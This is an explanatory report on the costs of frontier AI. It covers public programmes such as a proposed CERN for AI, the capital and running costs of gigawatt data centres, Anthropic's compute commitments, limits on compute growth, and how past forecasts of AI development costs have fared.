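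Speed is a problem for any programme that needs several governments to agree. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, the legal form EuroHPC uses, because EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. A treaty organisation like the original CERN would take years. But EuroHPC then struggled to hire. European auditors found that it had added only 21 people, for a total of 36, which EuroHPC blamed on a shortage of administrative staff and specialists. EFAI has about a thirtieth of the money in the CERN for AI plan and will start work almost three years after that plan appeared. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5-fold a year, which is about 40-fold in three years.

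*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple probability model to show that some repeated work is justified under uncertainty, because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but that competing firms can do too much of it. Experiments take most of a developer's research compute, and companies rarely publish the ones that fail, so their rivals probably repeat many of them. A joint programme could save a lot by having its teams share those results. But the teams would also share a leadership, and if it misjudges which ideas are promising, it could steer every team away from the one that would have worked. Separate funders are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

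Supporters also expect a large cluster to attract researchers, many of whom left universities because they couldn't test ideas at scale. Juijn and colleagues cite figures showing that 71% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe still work there, while over 13% have gone to the US. Their budget of €500,000 per employee is well above the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues assumed for the median researcher. But it also has to cover the best researchers, and Google DeepMind has offered some of its own millions of dollars in shares, which a public institution can't do. SPRIND, however, takes no equity in its teams, so their founders can still become rich if their method works.

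The largest disagreement is over the cost of failure. Juijn and colleagues call large-scale investment "the conservative option". In their view, most of the value goes to whoever has the best models, so a programme that is too small earns almost nothing, whereas a large one that fails can still rent out its chips. By the formula Cottier and colleagues used, if hardware keeps 72% of its value each year, the €18 billion of chips and networking would be worth €6.7 billion after three years. Counting the buildings at full price, about €13 billion would remain and €18 billion would be lost. The loss would be smaller if old chips held their value as well as they did in early 2026.

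By the same reasoning, the plan may now be too small. If second-best models earn little, then $12 billion a year is a poor bet against companies that spend several times as much, unless one of the neglected approaches needs far less compute. Petropoulos and colleagues, writing shortly after DeepSeek's success, thought this possible and argued that the richest developer wouldn't automatically win. A funder who agrees with them has less reason to buy 200,000 superchips before the trials are over.

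SPRIND begins with the trials, but it doesn't expect the whole effort to be cheap. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start its competition, welcomed the billion-dollar funding rounds of three European startups, including AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence. He said that Europe needs thirty such bets. At €1 billion each, they would cost €30 billion, almost exactly the price of the CERN for AI. Most of the money would come from investors, and each of the thirty companies would decide how to spend its share.

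## What infrastructure would later stages of development need?

A method that works in a small trial needs a much bigger computer to produce a frontier system. For the largest data centres, electricity is often harder to get than land or buildings, so companies usually describe data centres by how much power they can draw. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about what a large nuclear reactor produces.

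Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre requires $38 billion in capital expenditure and costs $0.9 billion a year to operate. The estimate is for a typical US site that a cloud company owns and runs. The servers account for the one gigawatt, and cooling and other equipment add about 14% to that.

### Where the $38 billion goes

To combine purchases with running costs, Epoch AI turns most purchases into a yearly charge, using a standard formula:

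yearly charge = price × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Here *r* is the yearly return that investors expect and *n* is the number of years the asset lasts. For servers and networking the charge comes to 24% of the price, and for buildings, which last longer, to 13%. These rates and Epoch AI's totals imply roughly this split:

| Item | Up-front cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $24 billion | $5.8 billion |
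| Buildings, cooling, substations, cables and land | $14 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Electricity | | $0.6 billion |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and water | | $0.3 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.5 billion |

Servers make up 60% of the yearly cost. Electricity makes up only 7%, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and an average load of 71%. Doubling the electricity price would raise the yearly total from $8.5 billion to $9.1 billion. The lifespan of the chips affects the total far more. The yearly total is about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. Chips can run for more than seven years, but their owner may replace them once newer chips do the same work for much less.

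Some estimates for a gigawatt are higher, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI has also given a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, since some of the facility's power does not reach the servers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* describes an analysis by the research firm Bernstein in which mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third of the cost. Generators and turbines account for 6%, and transformers for 5%.

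### From a trial to a frontier fleet

The table applies Epoch AI's $38 billion and $8.5 billion to projects of very different sizes. For the two H100 rows, it uses the power of a standard eight-chip server, 10.2 kilowatts. The power figure for the CERN for AI is inferred from its capital budget.

| Project | Capacity | Server power | Price to buy | Yearly cost to an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team in the staged example's trials | 1,200 H100s | 0.0015 gigawatts | $58 million | $13 million |
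| A final run like Grok 4's, over 90 days | 114,000 H100s | 0.15 gigawatts | $5.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| CERN for AI, as proposed | 1 million H100-equivalents | 0.7 gigawatts | $28 billion | $6 billion |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 1.9 gigawatts | $72 billion | $16 billion |
| OpenAI or Anthropic at the end of 2026, forecast | Not estimated | 5–6 gigawatts each | $190–230 billion | $43–51 billion |

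OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts may include power for cooling, in which case the price would be about an eighth lower. A final training run needs a small fraction of a leading company's fleet, and a programme that only did research could stay well below a gigawatt for some time.

### Why developers rent

OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, as OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If that capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts, OpenAI paid about $14 billion per gigawatt, compared with $8.5 billion for an owner in Epoch AI's model. The difference covers the supplier's profit and the risk that the chips lose their value early. If the chips lasted only three years, an owner would pay $13 billion per gigawatt, almost as much as OpenAI.

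A developer without $38 billion to spare has little choice but to rent. Renting also lets it change suppliers and chip types. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), describes the company's approach as "partnering rather than owning" and says that it commits money in stages as demand appears.

Land with a large power connection and the right permits is also scarce, and other companies often already hold it. Anthropic uses sites from several developers at once for its expansion, so it doesn't have to build them one after another.

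Someone still has to buy the equipment that Anthropic leases, and Epoch AI traced how the purchase is financed. Apollo and Blackstone arranged $34.5 billion in debt for the chips, enough for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems on five-year leases. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the debt Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion, which lacks Broadcom's support and is repaid last, pays 8.5%.

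Project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to construct the buildings at five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of server capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the sites and supply Anthropic, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The two sets of loans come to at most $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the higher cost estimates.

### The largest sites in late 2026

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Friar points out that revenue grew at nearly the same rate and argues that more computing would have brought in customers faster. The figures fit that view, but revenue also pays for computing, so they can't show which caused the other to grow.

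SpaceX's Colossus 2 is the biggest data centre in the world. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres. Several of the sites below are still growing. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) is the source for the planned sizes of Abilene and Homer City. Berg and Ho warn that the plans were unclear and changing.

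| Site | Main user | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX and Anthropic | Target of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, probably about a gigawatt | Running and expanding |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Anthropic, renting from Amazon | 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Running |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | Anthropic, renting from SpaceX | 300,000 H100-equivalents | Running |
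| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 3.4 gigawatts planned in mid-2025 | Partly running |
| Homer City, Pennsylvania | Not settled in mid-2025 | 4.5 gigawatts planned in mid-2025 | In development |
| Fluidstack's five sites | Anthropic | 1.43 gigawatts together, the largest 0.43 | In development |

Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, should open its first phase in January 2028, by an Epoch AI estimate.

Cloud companies pay for most of this construction. Amazon and Google each planned to spend about $200 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expected the industry's AI capital expenditure to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. That would buy 26 one-gigawatt data centres a year at $38 billion each.

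Public money is small by comparison. The €10 billion the European Commission has offered for its seven AI gigafactories would pay for about 0.3 gigawatts of capacity, or 43 megawatts per site. Private investors and national governments would have to add several times as much before any of the gigafactories resembled the sites in the table.

### Anthropic's commitments, from $518 billion to $901 billion

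Anthropic's contracts for future computing are the best-documented example of what a leading developer expects to need. Seven different totals have appeared.

In September 2026, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story published by KSL, drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus. Figures published after the public filing on 26 October were higher. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave $542–567 billion, and Tully gave $630 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) gave up to $750 billion, and Mowshowitz gave roughly $800 billion.

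That filing left the overall total blank. Rijo reported that an amendment on 2 November put it at $895.4 billion. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that another amendment eight days later raised it to $900.9 billion.

| Total | What it includes | Period | What Anthropic can't cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Contracts with six suppliers | About ten years | About 80% |
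| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate for Google chips | One to 20 years | No breakdown |
| $630 billion | Seven service agreements and equipment leases | Differs by contract | 70%, or $441 billion |
| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud computing, plus chip leases | Differs by contract | "Much" of the cloud computing |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing | Differs by contract | No breakdown |
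| $895–901 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute | To 2045 | Probably about three-quarters |

The $518 billion includes at least $111.1 billion that Anthropic had promised to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, plus $161.2 billion it owed on leases linked to Broadcom. These largely fixed sums make up 80% of the total. The rest is up to $84.5 billion for computing from xAI, most of it cancellable at 90 days' notice, and more than $20 billion for computing from AMD.

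Forlini's range includes an estimated $125–150 billion of Google computing for 2028 to 2031. She dates the other $417 billion to 31 December 2025, but that seems to be a misreading. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started on that date. Anthropic must have signed most of the $417 billion later.

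The same account helps explain the higher totals. By 30 June 2026, the purchase commitments had grown to $265.6 billion and the leases to $321.4 billion, and agreements after June added about $245 billion. These add up to about $832 billion, although some of the filing's measures overlap. The commitments table excludes the Google estimate for 2028 to 2031. If the $900.9 billion total also excludes it, Anthropic's plans exceed $1 trillion.

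### What Anthropic owes, and when

Anthropic has to pay the three largest cloud companies whether or not it uses their computers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the updated spending minimums as $121.3 billion for Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion for Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can cancel a part of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to deliver that part.

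Other contracts are less binding. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or that carry termination rights. For example, up to $44.6 billion with the cloud company Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has not yet found, and Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda because Lambda missed a deadline, according to Patience. Subtracting the $213.8 billion from $895.4 billion leaves $682 billion, or 76%.

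The contracts with SpaceX can also end early. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave at 90 days' notice. Later deals raised the monthly price to about $3.1 billion. Anthropic could stop paying if demand fell, but SpaceX could also take its chips back before Anthropic's other sites were ready.

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, Anthropic would have to pay an average of $117 billion a year. That is three times its annualized compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 and 1.7 times its annualized revenue for the same quarter. The average drops to $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045, though new contracts would surely add to it.

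Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. Herrera and Kahn report that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company with too little capacity loses customers to competitors, while one with too much may be unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

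### Equipping its own data centres

Anthropic has started to rent buildings and chips separately, an approach it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power, then build and operate the data centre. Anthropic commits to the building first and chooses the chips later, when it knows more about demand and which chips are best. It can already run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The first site opened in 2026.

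Forlini puts the rent under the programme's five-year leases at $125.2 billion, before interest. Tully reports that in some cases Anthropic will buy the chips outright. This would greatly increase its capital expenditure but reduce its dependence on Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell competing models.

The new approach also brings longer obligations. Chip leases run for five years, but some power and building contracts run for 20, at prices that rise every year. At some sites Anthropic will pay for fuel for on-site gas plants, with no upper limit, so it takes on part of the risk of an energy business. A programme with three or five years of funding could rent chips for that long, but it couldn't credibly sign a 20-year power contract without a government or a large company behind it.

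### How large could a state-led project be?

Berg and Ho asked in July 2025 what the US government could build by the end of 2027 if it treated AI like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. They assumed that the government would take over private AI computing and spend 0.8% of GDP a year, or $244 billion, which matches Apollo's share of the economy at its peak.

They estimated the computing in two ways. Three years of that budget could pay for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if 80% went to hardware and performance per dollar improved by 30% a year. The second estimate started from Nvidia's sales. US companies already had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware and seemed likely to buy about $230 billion more each year, which together would amount to 27 million H100-equivalents. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, these would complete about 2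 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the estimate for Grok 4.

Berg and Ho put the power requirement at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Large power plants usually take about five years to build, but US companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas generation for 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project's orders priority. Berg and Ho thought the generating plants would cost only about $8 billion.

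The figure of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low because it assumes 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's later cost model assumes an average load of 71%, which would raise the figure to 13 gigawatts. The new gas plants would supply only two-thirds of that. At full load the chips would need 18.5 gigawatts, which is consistent with the planned spending, since $732 billion over three years would pay for 19 one-gigawatt data centres at $38 billion each.

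Berg and Ho list other obstacles. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might both prompt such a project and cut off its chip supply. Such a large jump in scale would also need test runs, which take time regardless of funding.

Private spending has since overtaken the plan. The $244 billion is about a quarter of the industry's capital expenditure in 2026. Even Anthropic's commitments for the late 2020s, at $117 billion a year, come close to the $122 billion equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. A government could still help by concentrating computing resources. Berg and Ho estimated that just pooling existing computers would allow larger training runs about a year sooner.

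### How long can computing grow fourfold a year?

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled. Epoch AI points out that a developer can outgrow the total only until it uses most of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% at the end of 2025. If they start from 20%, their share after *t* years is:

20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

This share passes 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX also want more chips. If the five largest developers together started with 45% and each grew fourfold a year, they would use every AI chip in the world before the end of 2028.

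From then on, the leaders could quadruple their computing each year only if the whole industry did too. Chip performance per dollar improves by 30% to 49% a year, on Epoch AI's estimates, so the industry's spending would have to grow 2.7-fold to 3.1-fold annually. Epoch AI itself says only that spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

| Year | Growth of 70%, the recent rate at cloud companies | Doubling | 2.7-fold growth |
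|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | $2 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | $4 trillion | $7.2 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | $8 trillion | $19 trillion |

The last figure is about a sixth of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is possible only if AI speeds up the economy dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop without that speedup, because even at a constant $1 trillion a year, companies would keep adding increasingly better chips.

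Projections for the next few years imply a slowdown. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would be growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. At that rate, OpenAI alone would have 188 gigawatts in 2030, more than the 156 gigawatts that the consulting firm McKinsey projects for all data centres. Based on Anthropic's deals, 22V Research (2026) expects the company to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade, though it warns that the timing is imprecise. At $8.5 billion a gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would cost $255 billion a year, more than twice the average annual amount Anthropic has committed to pay. Some of those gigawatts may be buildings for which Anthropic hasn't ordered chips.

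A lack of power may slow construction before a lack of money does. A large data centre can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while a large power plant takes much longer, which is one reason developers build their own gas generation. Memory is another constraint. High-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data, rose from 52% of chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, so a memory shortage now raises the price of every chip.

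Cash is also tighter because the cloud companies' capital expenditure has caught up with their operating cash flow. Smaller suppliers are affected most. Patience notes that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15%, a sign that lenders see a real chance of not being repaid. Sean reports that some of the computing Microsoft rents from others is arriving later than planned.

### Could better methods or weaker demand make the sites unnecessary?

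Better methods have cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability by at least threefold a year, and the cost of running a model at that level has fallen even faster. If a task needs one-thirteenth as much computing next year, the same chips will stay busy only if customers use 13 times as much AI. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chipmakers ship through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. Many customers might accept the efficient models, which could leave some chips idle.

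So far, demand has absorbed the savings. The price of renting an H100 rose in early 2026, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers want more computing than it has. Companies that sell AI have an incentive to say this, but their customers report the same shortage. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. But a shortage at today's prices doesn't guarantee enough demand for capacity that opens in 2029. If demand falls short, developers with fixed contracts will lose money, and smaller groups will be able to rent the unwanted chips cheaply.

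For a research programme, the computing its own method needs matters more than the industry's total. Suppose one of the five teams in the staged example found a way to train a model like Grok 4 with a hundredth of the computing. The final run would then take about 90 days on the team's 1,200 H100s, so the team could match a mid-2025 frontier model without a new building. To pass the companies that were ahead by then, it would probably still want a gigawatt data centre, because its method would presumably also get better results with more computing.

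## How have earlier estimates of the money needed held up?

Published estimates of the cost of building very capable AI range from $10 million in 2010 to $7 trillion in 2024. The small estimates were far too low for the methods that eventually worked. Most of the large ones were too high for a single training run, but close to what developers now spend on data centres or on a year of research.

### The small estimates of 2010 and 2015

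Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI with human-like breadth, published an itemised budget on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben, in October 2010. He asked for 33 people at an average of $130,000 each, or $4.3 million a year. Hardware and an office would bring that to $5 million a year, or $25 million over the five years he wanted. He thought $10 million might be enough with mostly local staff in Brazil or China, and $35 million in Silicon Valley.

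The money would pay for an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated character that people could then teach and study. He thought this might take three to eight years, and that reaching the level of a great scientist might not take much longer. In another estimate, he wrote that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether his design could reach human level.

Nobody gave Goertzel the $25 million, so his estimate was never properly tested. His company SingularityNET raised about $36 million in 2017 by selling a cryptocurrency token, but it also had to fund projects other than his design, OpenCog. OpenCog has not produced a system near the frontier. His budget was also very different from a modern one. Hardware and the office together would have taken 14%, because he planned for programmers to write most of the system's parts. At Z.ai, research compute alone took 59% of costs.

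When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its backers committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected "to only spend a tiny fraction of this in the next few years" (announcement republished by the Future of Life Institute, 2015). That was literally correct, since donors gave only about $135 million over several years. But OpenAI later wrote that its leaders had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. In 2025 the company spent $1 billion about every eleven days.

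Anthropic's founders made a better early estimate. In *Improving AI*, Dario Amodei and the investor Anjney Midha (2023) recall a phone call in which Midha asked Amodei what he needed to get going. Amodei said about "$500", Midha offered to find $500,000, and Amodei explained that he meant $500 million. Anthropic's first two rounds raised $704 million, so this was a good estimate of the cost of getting started.

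### Amodei's models for $1 billion and $10 billion

In the same 2023 conversation, Amodei said the most expensive models cost about $100 million, give or take a factor of two. He expected several companies to have models costing around $1 billion in 2024. He expected the cost to reach several billion dollars, perhaps even $10 billion, in 2025.

Amodei gave similar figures to the journalist Ezra Klein in April 2024, according to a transcript on the blog New Savanna (2024). He said that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that costs would move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. In November 2024, Data Center Dynamics reported a slightly later schedule, with a few billion dollars in 2025 and above $10 billion in 2026. Amodei thought companies would want to build $100 billion clusters by 2027.

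These forecasts don't all measure the same cost. In April 2024 Amodei described the cost as the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run and the hourly rent, which gives the price of a training run. By November he was talking about clusters, which companies keep after a run ends. The table compares his figures with three costs he could have meant.

| Year | Amodei's forecast | Costliest final run with a published estimate | Price of a large cluster or data centre | One developer's research compute for the year |
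|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $1 billion | Somewhat under $0.5 billion (GPT-4.5, released in February 2025) | $2–5 billion, with buildings (GPT-4.5's cluster) | $5 billion (OpenAI) |
| 2025 | A few billion, perhaps $10 billion | $0.49 billion (Grok 4) | Over $7 billion (Colossus) | $10.6 billion (OpenAI, payments to Microsoft only) |
| 2026 | $5–10 billion, later "above $10 billion" | Nothing above Grok 4 | $35 billion (Project Rainier) | Over $4.5 billion in six months (Anthropic) |

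If Amodei's forecasts are read as the price of a final training run, they were about double the actual figure for 2024 and roughly four to twenty times too high for 2025. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost even less, at a few tens of millions of dollars each, though Amodei had expected the next models to approach $1 billion. If the forecasts are read as the price of a cluster, they were about right for 2025 and too low for the other two years. If they are read as the cost of a year of research compute, they were too low for 2024 and about right after that.

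Amodei's forecast can be read a fourth way, as the cost of developing one model, including its experiments. His starting point of $100 million fits this reading well, since GPT-4 cost about that much to develop and its final training run cost only $40 million. With the multiplier of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used to account for experiments, GPT-4.5 would have cost $0.6–1.9 billion to develop. On this reading, his forecast for 2024 was correct.

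Nobody has published the cost of a 2026 training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, and final runs take 10–23% of the research half, as Denain and Wu found, OpenAI's final runs in 2026 would cost $2.5–5.8 billion in total. A single model could therefore cost well over $1 billion, but probably not $10 billion.

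The $100 billion cluster isn't due until 2027. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would draw about 2.6 gigawatts. By mid-2025 developers had plans for larger sites at Abilene and Homer City, so companies have the ambition Amodei described. It is much less certain that anyone will finish such a site in 2027.

Cottier and colleagues' more modest forecast for the cost of final training runs is roughly on course. According to Epoch AI's summary of their study, the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 would grow to about $310 million by July 2025 and $740 million by July 2026. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost an estimated $490 million to train. In July 2026, the costliest known run on Poleg's chart was still in the hundreds of millions.

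### Alexander's $75 billion GPT-6

In February 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the training costs of OpenAI's earlier models to project the cost of later ones. His very rough figures were $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4. He also gave an estimate of $2.5 billion for GPT-5, which he called "extremely unreliable". By these figures, each model cost 25 to 100 times as much as the one before. Assuming a typical increase of 30 times, he expected GPT-6 to cost $75 billion or more and GPT-7 to cost $2 trillion. He also calculated that training GPT-6 over six months would draw about 10 gigawatts.

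GPT-5 cost much less than the figure Alexander used. If its final training run took an eighth of Grok 4's operations, that run cost perhaps $60–100 million, which is 25 to 40 times less.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, after about eight months of training according to the log *GPT 6*. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its cost, but the forecast of $75 billion is one and a half times what the company committed to spend on all its compute that year. The forecast looks more accurate as the price of hardware, since buying all the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion. But most of those chips were running other experiments or serving customers.

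Alexander's prices applied to models a full generation apart, whatever their developers named them. He assumed that each generation would need 30 times as much compute as the last, so his GPT-6 would need 900 times as much as GPT-4, or about 10²⁸ operations by his figures. That is roughly 18 times the estimate for Grok 4. No developer has reported a run of that size, so his price for GPT-6, defined this way, is still untested. OpenAI has meanwhile built much better models than GPT-4 without needing a run that large.

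He also described a feedback loop, which has held up better than his price estimate. If each generation of AI excites investors enough, or makes the next generation cheaper, somebody pays for the next one. Otherwise the boom ends. He thought investors might stop if GPT-5 was only an incremental improvement. So far they have kept investing, and they now have revenue from customers as a reason to continue.

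### The $7 trillion plan and the trillion-dollar cluster

Alexander was responding to news in the *Wall Street Journal* that Sam Altman was talking to investors about a huge expansion of the world's chip-making capacity, which might require $5–7 trillion. The plan involved chip factories and power supply for a whole industry, so the figure was not an estimate of what a model costs.

It was fanciful to expect one person to raise $7 trillion. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's own commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, a fifth of that. The figure is less far-fetched as spending by the whole industry. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the AI capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and according to Epoch AI the industry was approaching $1 trillion a year. If spending stayed at $1 trillion a year from 2027, the total would reach $7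 trillion at the end of 2033.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most specific forecast of hardware in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster to grow about tenfold every two years:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 1 million | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions of dollars |
| 2028 | About 10 million | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions |
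| 2030 | About 100 million | 100 gigawatts | Over $1 trillion |

Aschenbrenner's estimate for 2026 was very close. Epoch AI puts Project Rainier at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts and $35 billion. SpaceX is aiming for twice that capacity at Colossus 2. Aschenbrenner also expected total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027, which now looks likely.

The trillion-dollar cluster that Aschenbrenner forecast is four years away, and its price already looks too low for its planned 100 gigawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $3.8 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy only about 26 gigawatts. He was also writing about clusters for training, but the sites that match his forecast serve customers as well, so their size is weak evidence of how large single training runs have become.

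### How Cotra put a price on a capability

Alexander and Amodei both extended a trend in prices. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, started from a capability instead and tried to work out when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. She defined this on the podcast AXRP (2021) as software that makes economic growth about ten times faster.

Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, so Ajeya Cotra based her guesses, or "anchors", on biology. Holden Karnofsky explains on his blog, Cold Takes, that the basic question is what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try.

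The calculation has four steps:

1. **Compute required.** Cotra put a model that matches the brain at 10¹⁶ operations per second. That includes a tenfold allowance for evolution being a better designer than engineers, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains. Training multiplies this by the length of each practice attempt and the number of attempts.
2. **Algorithmic progress.** Better methods reduce the requirement each year.
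3. **Chip prices.** A dollar buys more operations each year.
4. **Willingness to spend.** The largest sum anyone will pay for one run also grows.

Someone can afford the run once:

required FLOP in 2020 ÷ *a*ᵗ ≤ FLOP per dollar × largest budget for a run

Here *a* is the yearly rate of algorithmic progress and *t* is the number of years since 2020. Cotra repeated this for several anchors, such as longer and shorter practice attempts, or all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. She then combined the results from these anchors, giving more weight to those she found more plausible.

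For example, suppose the model needs 10¹⁵ attempts of 100 seconds each. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, it would need 10¹⁶ × 100 × 10¹⁵, or 10³³, operations with 2020 methods. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025 and that this number would double every 2.5 years. She put the largest budget at $1 billion in 2025 and assumed it would double every two years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's output. All amounts are in 2020 dollars.

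In 2025, then, the largest run would have 4 × 10²⁶ operations, far too few. How soon the gap closes depends on *a*:

| Algorithmic progress | When the run becomes affordable | Its price then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year, about Cotra's rate | 2040 | $190 billion |
| 1.7-fold a year, the rate in her main source | 2035 | $39 billion |
| 3-fold a year, Epoch AI's later estimate | 2030 | $6 billion |

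The capability is the same in every row, but its price varies by a factor of 30. Faster progress lowers the price because the run needs fewer operations and because it happens sooner, when budgets have had less time to grow.

Cotra's estimate of the largest training run in 2025 was close, partly by luck. She estimated 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶. Her budget was 2.5 times too high, since Grok 4's cost of $490 million is about $390 million in 2020 dollars. But she also underestimated by a factor of about three how much computation a dollar would buy, so the two errors almost cancelled.

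Ajeya Cotra's large error was underestimating algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, compares her inputs with data that Epoch AI published later. She had expected the combined effect of more compute and better methods to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her central date for transformative AI was in the 2050s. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also accounts for AI's help with AI research, gave 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

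Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 a developer needed 44 times fewer operations to match AlexNet, a famous classifier from 2012. She suspected that progress on a much broader task would be slower, so she lowered the rate of progress in her estimate. She wrote in her report that she had spent the least time on this part. Later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks near the frontier than on old, easy ones.

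Other forecasters predicted spending less accurately. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament. With the tournament's figures, her model puts the cost of the largest training run at $35 million in the mid-2020s, doubling every 8.4 years. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $300 million in 2050, but Grok 4's training run had already cost more than that by 2025.

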